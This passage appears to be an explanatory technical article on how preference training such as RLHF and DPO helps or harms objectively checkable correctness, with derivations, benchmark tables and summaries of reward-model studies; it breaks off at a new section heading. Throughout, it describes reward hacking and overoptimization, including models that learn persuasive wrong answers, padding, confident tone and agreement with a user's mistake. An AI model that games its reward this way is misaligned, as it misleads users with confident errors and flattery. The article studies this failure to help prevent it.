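# When optimizing subjective quality helps or harms objectively checkable correctness

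## Subjective quality, checkable correctness and how each is trained

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. This training alone does not produce an assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only this training. Given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it supplies the right name and then continues with calendar trivia and scraps of web pages. Developers therefore train such a model further, in a stage called post-training, with two different targets.

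Subjective quality is what a person, or a model imitating one, prefers in an answer, such as helpfulness, tone, style or clarity. Checkable correctness is whether an answer meets a standard that does not depend on taste, such as matching a reference answer, passing a test suite or agreeing with a source of facts. Developers usually train for both, and both kinds of training change the same network, so training for one can affect the other. Spillover is the change in checkable correctness that comes from optimizing subjective quality, and it can be positive or negative.

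### One answer scored both ways

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a reward model scores three versions of a one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment that illustrates quantum superposition. A reward model learns from human or AI comparisons to give any answer a preference score.

| Version of the answer | Fact check | Preference score |
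|---|---|---|
| Names superposition | right | 4.48 |
| Same sentence, with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" | wrong | 4.47 |
| The wrong sentence plus a clause on the paradoxes of quantum mechanics | wrong | 4.66 |

The reward model barely separates the first two versions, and it gives its highest score to a longer, wrong answer. This pattern was common at the time. When Liu, Yao and colleagues paired a right answer with a wrong one in a more attractive style (longer, or with more formatting), a leading reward model of 2024 scored the right one higher in only 46.6% of cases, slightly below chance. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 86.5% on the same kind of pair for its reward model with 8 billion parameters, compared with 49.3% for that model's predecessor. How much the two scores differ depends a good deal on the reward model.

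### Where the two targets overlap

Someone who picks the "better" of two answers is partly rewarding correctness. Lambert prints a typical five-point rating scale that combines several qualities in a single number, with the top grade requiring an answer to be correct, clear and notably helpful. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) similarly asked the contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant model, to weigh truthfulness along with everything else and flag made-up facts. When helpfulness and truthfulness conflicted, the contractors put helpfulness first in labelling training data and truthfulness first in the final evaluation. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so their ratings could also reflect a good deal of taste and error.

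In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested how well reward models' scores track correctness. They sampled 32 answers per question from one language model, checked each against the benchmark's answer key, and gave reward models pairs with one right and one wrong answer. On competition mathematics, the reward models picked the right answer 63 to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for a rule based only on length. The range was 53 to 59% on graduate-level science questions and 44 to 74% on short programs. Preference scores therefore carried information about correctness, but much less in some fields than in others.

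Part of that information comes from how people collect the labels. The annotators behind Skywork-Reward-V2 had to check factual claims with a search engine and have code executed before judging it. In a small-scale comparison, Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that plain human labelling raised a reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points, while labelling under the full protocol, which included tools and written guidelines, raised it by 3.2. A preference model trained on such labels learns from a fair amount of fact-checking, which matters for any experiment that credits preference training with a gain in accuracy.

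Still, as Lambert notes, the chosen answer in a comparison is often only better than the alternatives, and every answer in the set may be wrong.

Verifiers, the programs or models that check an answer against a reference, tests or rules, cover only the part of correctness that someone wrote down. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, found that rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer but reject 7 to 14% of right ones, typically because of notation or formatting. On general science questions, they reject 42 to 65% of right answers. Test suites for code tend to make the opposite error and accept faulty programs.

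A model can also reach the right final answer through bad reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a solution that sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and on the next line states the correct answer, x = 73. In another case, a mistaken theory of which positions win a game happens to give the right count for the range in the problem. It is less clear how often this happens. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 reasoning traces that contain an error but end in the right answer. In 22 of them, the error was a side remark, a slip that the model repaired, or a miscalculation that did not affect the result. Only two had no valid argument for the answer. The problem looks worse in olympiad mathematics, where human annotators for *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) traced most of the flawed solutions in their dataset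 to logical fallacies and guessing. Gupta and Joshi point out that whether a lucky answer counts as a verifier's mistake depends on whether the designer wanted to reward right answers or sound reasoning.

### The training methods

Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ an answer, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ writes $y$ in reply to $x$.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. For InstructGPT this stage used about 13,000 prompts. The objective is

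$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Training with this formula makes the example answers as probable as possible. The formula does not distinguish good examples from bad ones, so the model copies their errors as well as their style.

People find it easier to judge answers than to write them, so the next stage collects comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues showed contractors between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which makes 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. The Bradley-Terry model turns such pairs into scores. It assumes that each answer has a hidden reward $r$ and that

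$$p(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the rater prefers $y_1$. The larger the gap in reward, the more likely a rater is to pick the answer with the higher one. To train a reward model $r_\phi$, developers minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

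which pushes the score of each preferred answer $y_w$ above that of the rejected answer $y_l$. Only differences enter the formula. Add ten points to every answer to a prompt and nothing changes, so no particular score means "correct". If one reads the scores for Schrödinger's cat as Bradley-Terry rewards, the gap of 0.18 between the long wrong answer and the right one predicts that raters would choose the wrong one about 54% of the time.

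Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to score well with the reward model:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Training rewards the model for answers that score high and penalizes it for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the supervised fine-tuned model. The KL divergence measures the drift, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is included because a reward model is reliable only on answers like those it was trained on. As answers become less like those, the score can keep rising while real quality falls.

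The optimum has an exact form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big).$$

Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A small bias in the reward can therefore produce a large bias in the answers. With $\beta=1$, the gap of 0.18 in the cat example multiplies the odds of the long wrong answer over the right one by 1.2. With $\beta=0.1$, it multiplies them by $e^{1.8}$, or about six, although raters would be nearly evenly split between the two answers.

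Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solve the last equation for the reward and put the result into the Bradley-Terry formula, where $Z(x)$ cancels because it is the same for both answers. What remains is a loss on the language model itself. The score $s_\theta$ of an answer is now the change in its log-probability since the reference model, multiplied by $\beta$:

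$$s_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The loss has the same shape as the one for the reward model, with this score in place of the learned reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Training should make preferred answers more probable, and rejected answers less probable, than they are under the reference model, with the largest updates on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The loss contains no term for truth, so if the labels favour style, the update will too.

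Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a method that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced under that name, keeps the RLHF objective and swaps the reward model for a verifier $v$:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[v(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The reward is usually 1 if the model's answer passes the check and 0 if it fails, regardless of how pleasant the answer is to read. GRPO, a common algorithm for this kind of training, samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers pass or all fail, the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

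RLHF and RLVR thus differ in the reward and can use the same prompts. In some experiments, for example, *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model to score solutions to mathematics problems.

### The benchmarks

Six benchmarks measure checkable correctness and two, at the bottom of the table, measure subjective quality.

| Benchmark | Content | Score |
|---|---|---|
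| MATH500 | 500 competition mathematics problems | share of final answers that match the reference |
| AIME | 30 problems a year from a US high-school contest | the same, often as an average over many attempts |
| LiveCodeBench | programming-contest problems with release dates, so that testers can leave out any that a model may have met in training | share of programs that pass hidden tests |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 real issues from open-source Python projects | share of code changes that pass the project's tests |
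| TruthfulQA | 817 questions that invite a popular misconception | share of truthful answers |
| SimpleQA | about 4,300 short factual questions, each with a single answer | correct, incorrect or not attempted |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 user instructions | how often a judge model prefers the answer to GPT-4 Turbo's |
| Arena-Hard | 500 difficult user prompts | how often a judge model prefers the answer to that of an older GPT-4 |

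Judge models tend to favour long and heavily formatted answers, so both preference benchmarks have a correction. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2 estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were the same length. Arena-Hard's style control statistically adjusts for length and Markdown formatting. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, style control lowered the score of a model trained on chat prompts from 79.4% to 77.0% but did not change the models' ranking. Neither correction adjusts for a confident tone or flattery.

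The level of a win rate means little on its own because it depends on the judge. When Yin and colleagues had two judge models rate the same AlpacaEval answers from one model, its win rate was 61.2% with Qwen2-72B-Instruct as judge and 21.9% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both judges still ranked the models in the same order. Factual benchmarks have a different limitation. Ouyang and colleagues say that TruthfulQA and their own count of made-up facts together capture only a small part of what people mean by truthfulness.

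### What a lower score can mean

Some drops in benchmark scores are noise. An AIME exam set has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. When Yin and colleagues trained the same configuration twice with different random seeds, the two models differed by up to 2.1 points on most benchmarks and by 4 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

If the drop is larger than that, the model may have lost the ability, or it may still have the ability but give a different answer by default. It may also give the right answer in a form that the scoring program cannot read. These cases call for different remedies, but all three can produce the same score.

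Changed format is the easiest to test for, because the same answers can be scored again once the scoring is fixed. Yin and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B-Base often wrote the characters `\n` where its Python programs needed real line breaks. Converting them raised its score on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, from 9.8% to 43.1% without any change to the model. Gupta and Joshi report that the way a script extracts final answers can by itself shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

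Yin and colleagues classified each wrong answer on MATH500 as a formatting or reasoning error, using a judge model, fixed rules and a final manual check. Reinforcement learning cut reasoning errors from 26.6% of all problems to around 20%. Formatting errors never exceeded 1.8%, so fixing them could not account for the gain.

Two further results point to format as a cause of low scores. After fine-tuning on long mathematics solutions, a model in the same study fell from 43.4% to 10.1% on GPQA-Diamond, whose questions offer four options. Blind guessing would score about 25%, so ignorance alone cannot explain the result, and many answers must have been missing or unreadable. In the second case, one epoch (a single pass over the training prompts) of RLVR on mathematics left a model at 7.3% on HumanEval, another programming test, where the base model had scored 58.5%. A run of five epochs reached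 81.1% with almost no programming among its prompts, a recovery too fast to be explained by relearning. Yin and colleagues attribute such early scores mostly to how quickly each run picks up the expected response format.

Rescoring old answers is safer than asking the questions again in a new form, because the form of a question can change its difficulty. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) removed the answer options from multiple-choice problems in mathematics and engineering. Scores fell by 10 to 20%, and the score of OpenAI's o3 fell from 69.1 to 62.9. At least one strong model had been working backwards from the options.

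Changed choice needs new answers from the model. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. From $n$ attempts of which $c$ are right, testers estimate it as

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If a model's success rate per attempt on a problem falls from 60% to 20%, its pass@1 drops by two thirds, but its chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is still 97%. The model can still solve the problem but does so less often. Training can also improve results with few attempts per problem while worsening them with many. On the 2026 AIME, Yin and colleagues' RLVR model beat its base model with few attempts per problem, but with 32 attempts it solved 30.0% of the problems and the base model solved 36.7%. That is a difference of only two problems out of 30, so the result illustrates how the measure works but is weak evidence of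 a loss.

Pass@k is of little use on questions that can be guessed, such as multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, because enough attempts will hit the right option by luck. A better test for these is to change the instructions by asking for only the fact, leaving out the user's opinion, or showing a few worked examples first. SimpleQA also helps because it counts unanswered questions separately from wrong answers. If a model's correct answers turn into "not attempted", the model may just have become more cautious.

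If none of this brings the right answer back, the diagnosis is that the model has lost the ability. That diagnosis is provisional, since a better prompt or more attempts might still succeed. A short round of retraining gives more evidence. If a handful of examples restores the old score on questions they do not cover, the ability was probably still in the network. If the model needs about as much data as it took to learn the skill originally, the loss was probably real.

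## How a preference score can raise accuracy and then lower it

Preference training affects accuracy in two ways. It changes how often a model answers correctly on the prompts it trains on. It also changes what the model writes for other prompts, because the same parameters produce every answer. A short formula describes each effect. The formula for the training prompts also accounts for overoptimization, in which accuracy at first rises with the preference score and then falls as the score keeps rising.

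### The effect on the training prompts

Fix one prompt, so that $x$ can drop out of the notation. Let $c(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\lambda=1/\beta$. A large $\lambda$ means a weak KL penalty and therefore strong optimization. The RLHF optimum is then

$$\pi_\lambda(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)}}{Z(\lambda)},\qquad Z(\lambda)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)},$$

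and the model's accuracy is $\mathbb{E}_\lambda[c]$, the total probability of its correct answers. Its rate of change takes three lines to derive:

$$\begin{aligned}
\frac{d}{d\lambda}\log Z(\lambda)&=\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r],\\
\frac{d}{d\lambda}\pi_\lambda(y)&=\pi_\lambda(y)\,\big(r(y)-\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r]\big),\\
\frac{d}{d\lambda}\mathbb{E}_\lambda[c]&=\mathbb{E}_\lambda[rc]-\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r]\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[c]=\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(r,c).
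\end{aligned}$$

An answer gains probability when it scores above the model's current average and loses probability when it scores below. Accuracy therefore changes at a rate equal to the covariance of reward and correctness among the answers that the model gives at that moment. Since $c$ is always 0 or 1, the covariance has a simple reading. Writing $A$ for accuracy,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(r,c)=A(1-A)\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r\mid \text{right}]-\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r\mid \text{wrong}]\big).$$

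More optimization helps for as long as the model's right answers outscore its wrong ones on average.

That can stop being true during training, because training changes the mix of wrong answers. Suppose a model can give three answers to a question. A plain wrong answer has reward 0 and starts at 50% probability, a plain correct answer has reward 1 and starts at 49%, and a wrong but very persuasive answer has reward 3 and starts at 1%.

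| $\lambda$ | Plain, wrong | Plain, correct (accuracy) | Persuasive, wrong | Average reward | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 0.52 | +0.24 |
| 1 | 24.6% | 65.5% | 9.9% | 0.95 | +0.03 |
| 2 | 6.1% | 44.4% | 49.5% | 1.93 | −0.41 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 10.8% | 88.7% | 2.77 | −0.19 |

At first the plain wrong answer loses probability, and most of it goes to the correct answer. But the persuasive answer's probability grows faster, because each unit increase in $\lambda$ multiplies its weight by $e^3$, about 20, and the correct answer's weight by only 2.7. Accuracy peaks at 65.6% near $\lambda=1.07$, where the average reward reaches 1, the correct answer's score. The average reward never falls as $\lambda$ increases, since its rate of change is the variance of $r$, so a developer who watches only the reward would miss the drop in accuracy.

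Accuracy starts to fall later if the persuasive wrong answer is rarer at the start. If that answer began with a probability of 0.01%, accuracy would reach about 90% near $\lambda=2.6$ before falling. With unlimited optimization, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring answer, so accuracy ends at 100% if that answer is right and at zero if it is wrong.

The reward model in this example would do very well on a test built from the original model's answers. Given one right and one wrong answer from that model, it ranks the right one higher 98% of the time. When the answers come from the model at $\lambda=2$, the figure is 11%. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, prove a related result about attempts to remove a bias from a reward model. No score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the tester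 knows the true quality of every answer, because the outcome depends on which answers the model produces after training.

Real training runs usually stop short of the optimum, so the number of training steps plays much the same role as $\lambda$. Training also reinforces only the answers that the model happens to sample. In groups of 16 samples, an answer with a probability of 1% appears in about 15% of groups, and one with a probability of 0.01% appears in about one group in 600. Some flaws in a reward model may therefore stay harmless for a long time.

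With many prompts, the change in accuracy is the average of the within-prompt covariances between score and correctness, so a correlation over the whole dataset can mislead. If a reward model gives high scores to all answers to easy questions, its scores will correlate strongly with correctness across the dataset, but that correlation won't raise accuracy because training only compares answers to the same prompt.

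### The effect on other prompts

Let $J_A(\theta)$ be the preference objective on a set of prompts $A$, say requests for advice, and let $C_B(\theta)$ be the accuracy on another set $B$, say programming problems. One small training step on $A$ moves the parameters to $\theta'=\theta+\eta\nabla J_A(\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. To first order, accuracy on $B$ changes by

$$C_B(\theta')-C_B(\theta)\approx \eta\,\nabla C_B(\theta)\cdot\nabla J_A(\theta).$$

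The inner product is positive when the parameter changes that make advice more pleasing also tend to make programs more correct, negative when they tend to make programs less correct, and near zero when the two tasks depend on unrelated parameters. The approximation holds for a single small step. Both gradients change during training, so spillover that starts out positive can turn negative later. Common optimizers such as Adam also rescale each coordinate of the gradient, which changes the product.

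*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a report on reasoning models from NVIDIA, describes a case of each route. In early experiments, the researchers left mathematics prompts in the RLHF data, which lowered the score on the 2025 AIME by 2%. They then removed mathematics and competitive programming from RLHF and left both to later stages that used verifiers. After that change, preference training still lowered scores on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. Wang and colleagues suggest two causes: IFEval's prompts resemble those used in RLHF, and the qualities that the reward model scores highly can conflict with strict instructions. They did not test this explanation separately. In terms of the formula, similar prompts make the inner product large and conflicting goals make it negative. Scores rose on most of their other benchmarks, including mathematics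 and code.

### What preference scores track

Whether the covariance is positive depends on what the reward model has learned. Bradley-Terry training gives weight to anything that predicts the rater's choice. If raters often pick the longer answer because it is more complete, the reward model learns to reward length itself, including padding. More data of the same kind may not help because, as Lamparth and colleagues point out, many different reward functions can fit the same comparisons, however many there are.

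As with the score gap in the Schrödinger's cat example, a weak KL penalty magnifies even a small bonus for length. If a reward model adds 0.001 points per token (a word or piece of a word), 300 tokens of padding add 0.3 points, and with $\beta=0.1$ training multiplies the odds of the padded answer by about 20. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward can cancel the bonus. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that a penalty of $\omega$ per token changes the formula for the optimum only by replacing $r(x,y)$ with $r(x,y)-\omega|y|$, where $|y|$ is the length of the answer in tokens. If $\omega$ is larger than the hidden bonus, the model learns to be too brief.

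Besides length, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists bold text and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", among the features that can raise a score. Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models on RM-Bench and found that even the best had trouble with style.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five reward models, four of them at or near the top of the field. For each grade-school mathematics problem in a set, they prepared a wrong answer, a concise correct answer of about 170 words and a wordy correct answer of about 480. A reward model unaffected by length would score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was concise or wordy, but none of the five did. The oldest model performed at chance with the concise answers but did well with the wordy ones. Several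 newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, had the opposite fault and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one.

Expressions of doubt had a larger effect. Fein and colleagues put the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the answer. When only the correct answer had this hedge, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models gave the higher score to the one without the hedge. The models also gave high scores to answers that agreed with a user's mistake, a bias that matters most in conversation.

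Reward scores showed a weaker bias towards the writing style of particular language models. The correlation between reward and how typical an answer was of a given model averaged only about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models. A reward model may therefore favour phrasing familiar from the models that supplied its training data.

Human raters sometimes choose the shorter answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test set of votes from a public chatbot comparison site in which the losing answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the winning one and had at least as much formatting. There are enough of these votes to build a benchmark, so a reward model that always favors longer, more heavily formatted answers gets the raters' preferences wrong as well as the facts.

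### What happens when developers correct a bias

Most of the errors that reward models make when choosing answers to school mathematics problems seem to have causes other than length bias, because removing that bias barely raised accuracy. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal activations over wordy answers and over concise ones, took the difference as the direction that represents length, and removed the component along that direction before the model computed its score. They then had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers to grade-school mathematics problems. The link between score and length almost disappeared, but average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. On RewardBench 2, a general test of whether a reward model ranks the better answer first, the average fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

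Penalizing long answers to correct a preference score can also lower accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with one of the best public reward models and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens in an answer, with four runs at each setting. As the penalty rose, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that the model answers in its own words, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, did not change.

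Runs without the length penalty kept the original model's accuracy on TriviaQA, so the penalty caused the loss, not RLHF alone. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, that reward models score unhedged answers as confident, and that optimization then shifts from length to confidence. The model's stated confidence did rise, but only from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy fell by 15 points. Shorter answers may also have hurt accuracy in other ways, for instance by leaving the model less room to recall related facts before committing to an answer.

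They also re-examined a published method that adjusts rewards for length after the fact. Over a whole dataset of chat prompts, the method cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037, but this pooled correlation does not determine what training does. Among answers to the same prompt, all four of the stronger reward models ended up penalizing length, and three were more strongly linked to length than before. Selecting answers with one model's adjusted scores lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 3.6 points.

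### Experiments in which quality turns down

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

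They used two methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. Both methods first raised the gold score and later lowered it, while the proxy score went on rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the fitted curves were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

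The coefficient $a$ sets the initial gain, $b$ sets the strength of the decline, and both differ between methods. The formulas peak at $d=a/2b$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it with $n$ up to 60,000. Larger proxies and proxies trained on more data did better. A proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger language model gained less from the optimization, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance.

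The gold model is an estimate of taste, so these curves show that an imperfect copy of a preference stops being useful beyond some point. They don't directly measure whether the answers were true.

Gao and colleagues also worked out what simple random error would do. Let the proxy score be the gold score $X$ plus independent, normally distributed noise $Z$. Answers selected for a proxy score of $s$ then have an expected gold score of

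$$\mathbb{E}[X]+\big(s-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

The fraction is always positive, so this kind of noise makes the gain smaller than the proxy indicates but never reverses it. A decline requires errors that have more extreme values or that depend on the kind of answer, like the extra reward for persuasive wrong answers in the worked example.

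Training without a separate reward model has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4 to judge quality, and found that the curve for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off between drift and win rate but did not remove the decline, and may have made it worse.

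*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes a training run in which the reward for helpfulness rose while the language model's performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, fell. The reward came from a model that the developers had trained on 66,000 pairs of answers. Another DeepSeek model judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers shuffled, and the developers kept only pairs with clear verdicts. They also made sure that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths.

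Length was probably not the main flaw that training exploited, given how the developers had balanced the pairs. The published recipe used the reward model only on general prompts and used rule-based rewards on reasoning tasks. If the run with falling Codeforces results followed the same division, the reward model never scored a program, and the damage must have spread from other prompts. The report covers the episode in only a short paragraph and one graph, and it describes no matching run without the preference reward, so some of the decline might have other causes.

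The developers changed how they trained the final model because of this result. They used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks, because they had seen models exploit such rewards in large-scale training. The last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, and they used preference rewards only in the final 400, in an attempt to stop near the peak in the worked example.

A better reward model should move the peak further out, and NVIDIA's experiments support this. Wang and colleagues trained the same language model with reward models of several sizes, from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. The smallest and largest had similar scores on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2 (92.0 and 95.2), but quite different effects in training. With the 7B reward model, the language model raised its reward largely by writing longer answers, and its Arena-Hard score dropped substantially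 under style control. With the 72B reward model, answer lengths stayed much more stable. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME ended about 3 points higher with the larger reward model, and results on code differed by no more than 1 point.

A three-point difference on the AIME is about one problem, so the mathematics result is suggestive at best. The difference in answer length is harder to attribute to chance, and it agrees with Wang and colleagues' direct tests of the reward models, in which the smaller models responded more to style and the larger ones more to overall quality.

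Their attempts to prevent collapse when training with the 7B reward model show a similar pattern. One set of techniques allowed 550 useful training steps, and adding another technique extended this to 950. From the best checkpoint of the first run to the best of the second, the plain Arena-Hard score rose from 48.7 to 50.8, but the style-controlled score fell from 46.6 to 45.8 and accuracy on the 2025 AIME fell from 53.2% to 51.2%. These changes are consistent with early overoptimization, but each is small, and the two runs differed in method as well as length.

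### Whether a KL penalty prevents the turn

In the worked example, the KL penalty works only by limiting how far training goes. The peak is at a KL divergence of about 0.3 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), and $\lambda=3$ is at about 3.8. A strong enough penalty would hold the model near the peak, but the developer has to know where the peak is. Gao and colleagues also found that the penalty had the same effect as stopping early, since the gold score at a given distance from the starting model was the same with or without it. They warned that this finding might depend on their training settings.

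Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that in some cases the penalty offers no protection at all. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is error, and ask how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

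$$\lim_{t\to\infty} e^{st}\,P(X>t)=\infty\quad\text{for every } s>0.$$

If the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, some policy has an average reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. To construct it, leave the model almost unchanged but have it give answers with an enormous reward on rare occasions. Raising the average by $k$ with answers worth at least $t$ requires a probability of only about $k/t$, and the cost in KL divergence is roughly

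$$\frac{k}{t}\,\log\frac{k/t}{P(X>t)}.$$

Suppose $k=10$ and $t=1{,}000{,}000$. With a heavy tail, $P(X>t)=1/t^2$, the KL divergence is about 0.00015 nats, so small that an ordinary penalty on it would have almost no effect. The same construction with a light tail, $P(X>t)=e^{-t}$, gives about 10 nats because the extreme answers were far less probable to begin with. In the heavy-tailed case, the reward can therefore grow without limit while true quality stays no better than at the start.

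Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and quality are independent, both have light tails and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes expected quality grow without bound. They tested two public reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of texts, and the scores mostly appeared light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These tests suggest that the error in these models is light-tailed too, but the models are small by current standards, and the theorem's independence condition is much harder to meet.

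That condition is independence, which Kwa and colleagues say seems to fail in practice. The worked example has no extreme rewards, since none exceeds 3, but all of its error is on a wrong answer. The measured biases towards confident wording and agreement with the user similarly give a wrong answer extra reward for features that a careful right answer may lack. The theorem also assumes that quality has no upper limit, whereas correctness cannot exceed 1. Light tails rule out easy gains from very rare, very high rewards, but they do not stop accuracy from rising and then falling.

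Developers differ in how much they rely on the penalty. The first stage of reinforcement learning in *DeepSeek-R1* used a weak penalty ($\beta=0.001$) and replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty only limited drift since the last replacement. The second stage kept most of these settings. Another approach is to make the reward more conservative. Chen and colleagues added a term to DPO that discourages answers unlike those in the training data. This term alone gave a length-controlled AlpacaEval-style win rate of 5.5%, compared with 6.3% for ordinary DPO. Combined with corrections for length and faulty labels, it gave 7.6%. They measured preference, so their results don't show the effect on accuracy.

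At NVIDIA, the need for a penalty depended on the reward model. With the 7B version, Wang and colleagues used a KL penalty, averaged the training loss over whole answers and limited each reward to the range from −1 to 1. With the 72B version, they dropped all three measures and training remained stable for 600 steps. The best checkpoint scored 75.0% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 73.8% with the measures in place.

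## Preference training that improved mathematics and code

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 found that language models got better at mathematics, and in two cases at programming, after training on a preference score with few or no prompts from those fields. Such gains could have several causes, some unrelated to better reasoning.

### The same training with different prompts and rewards

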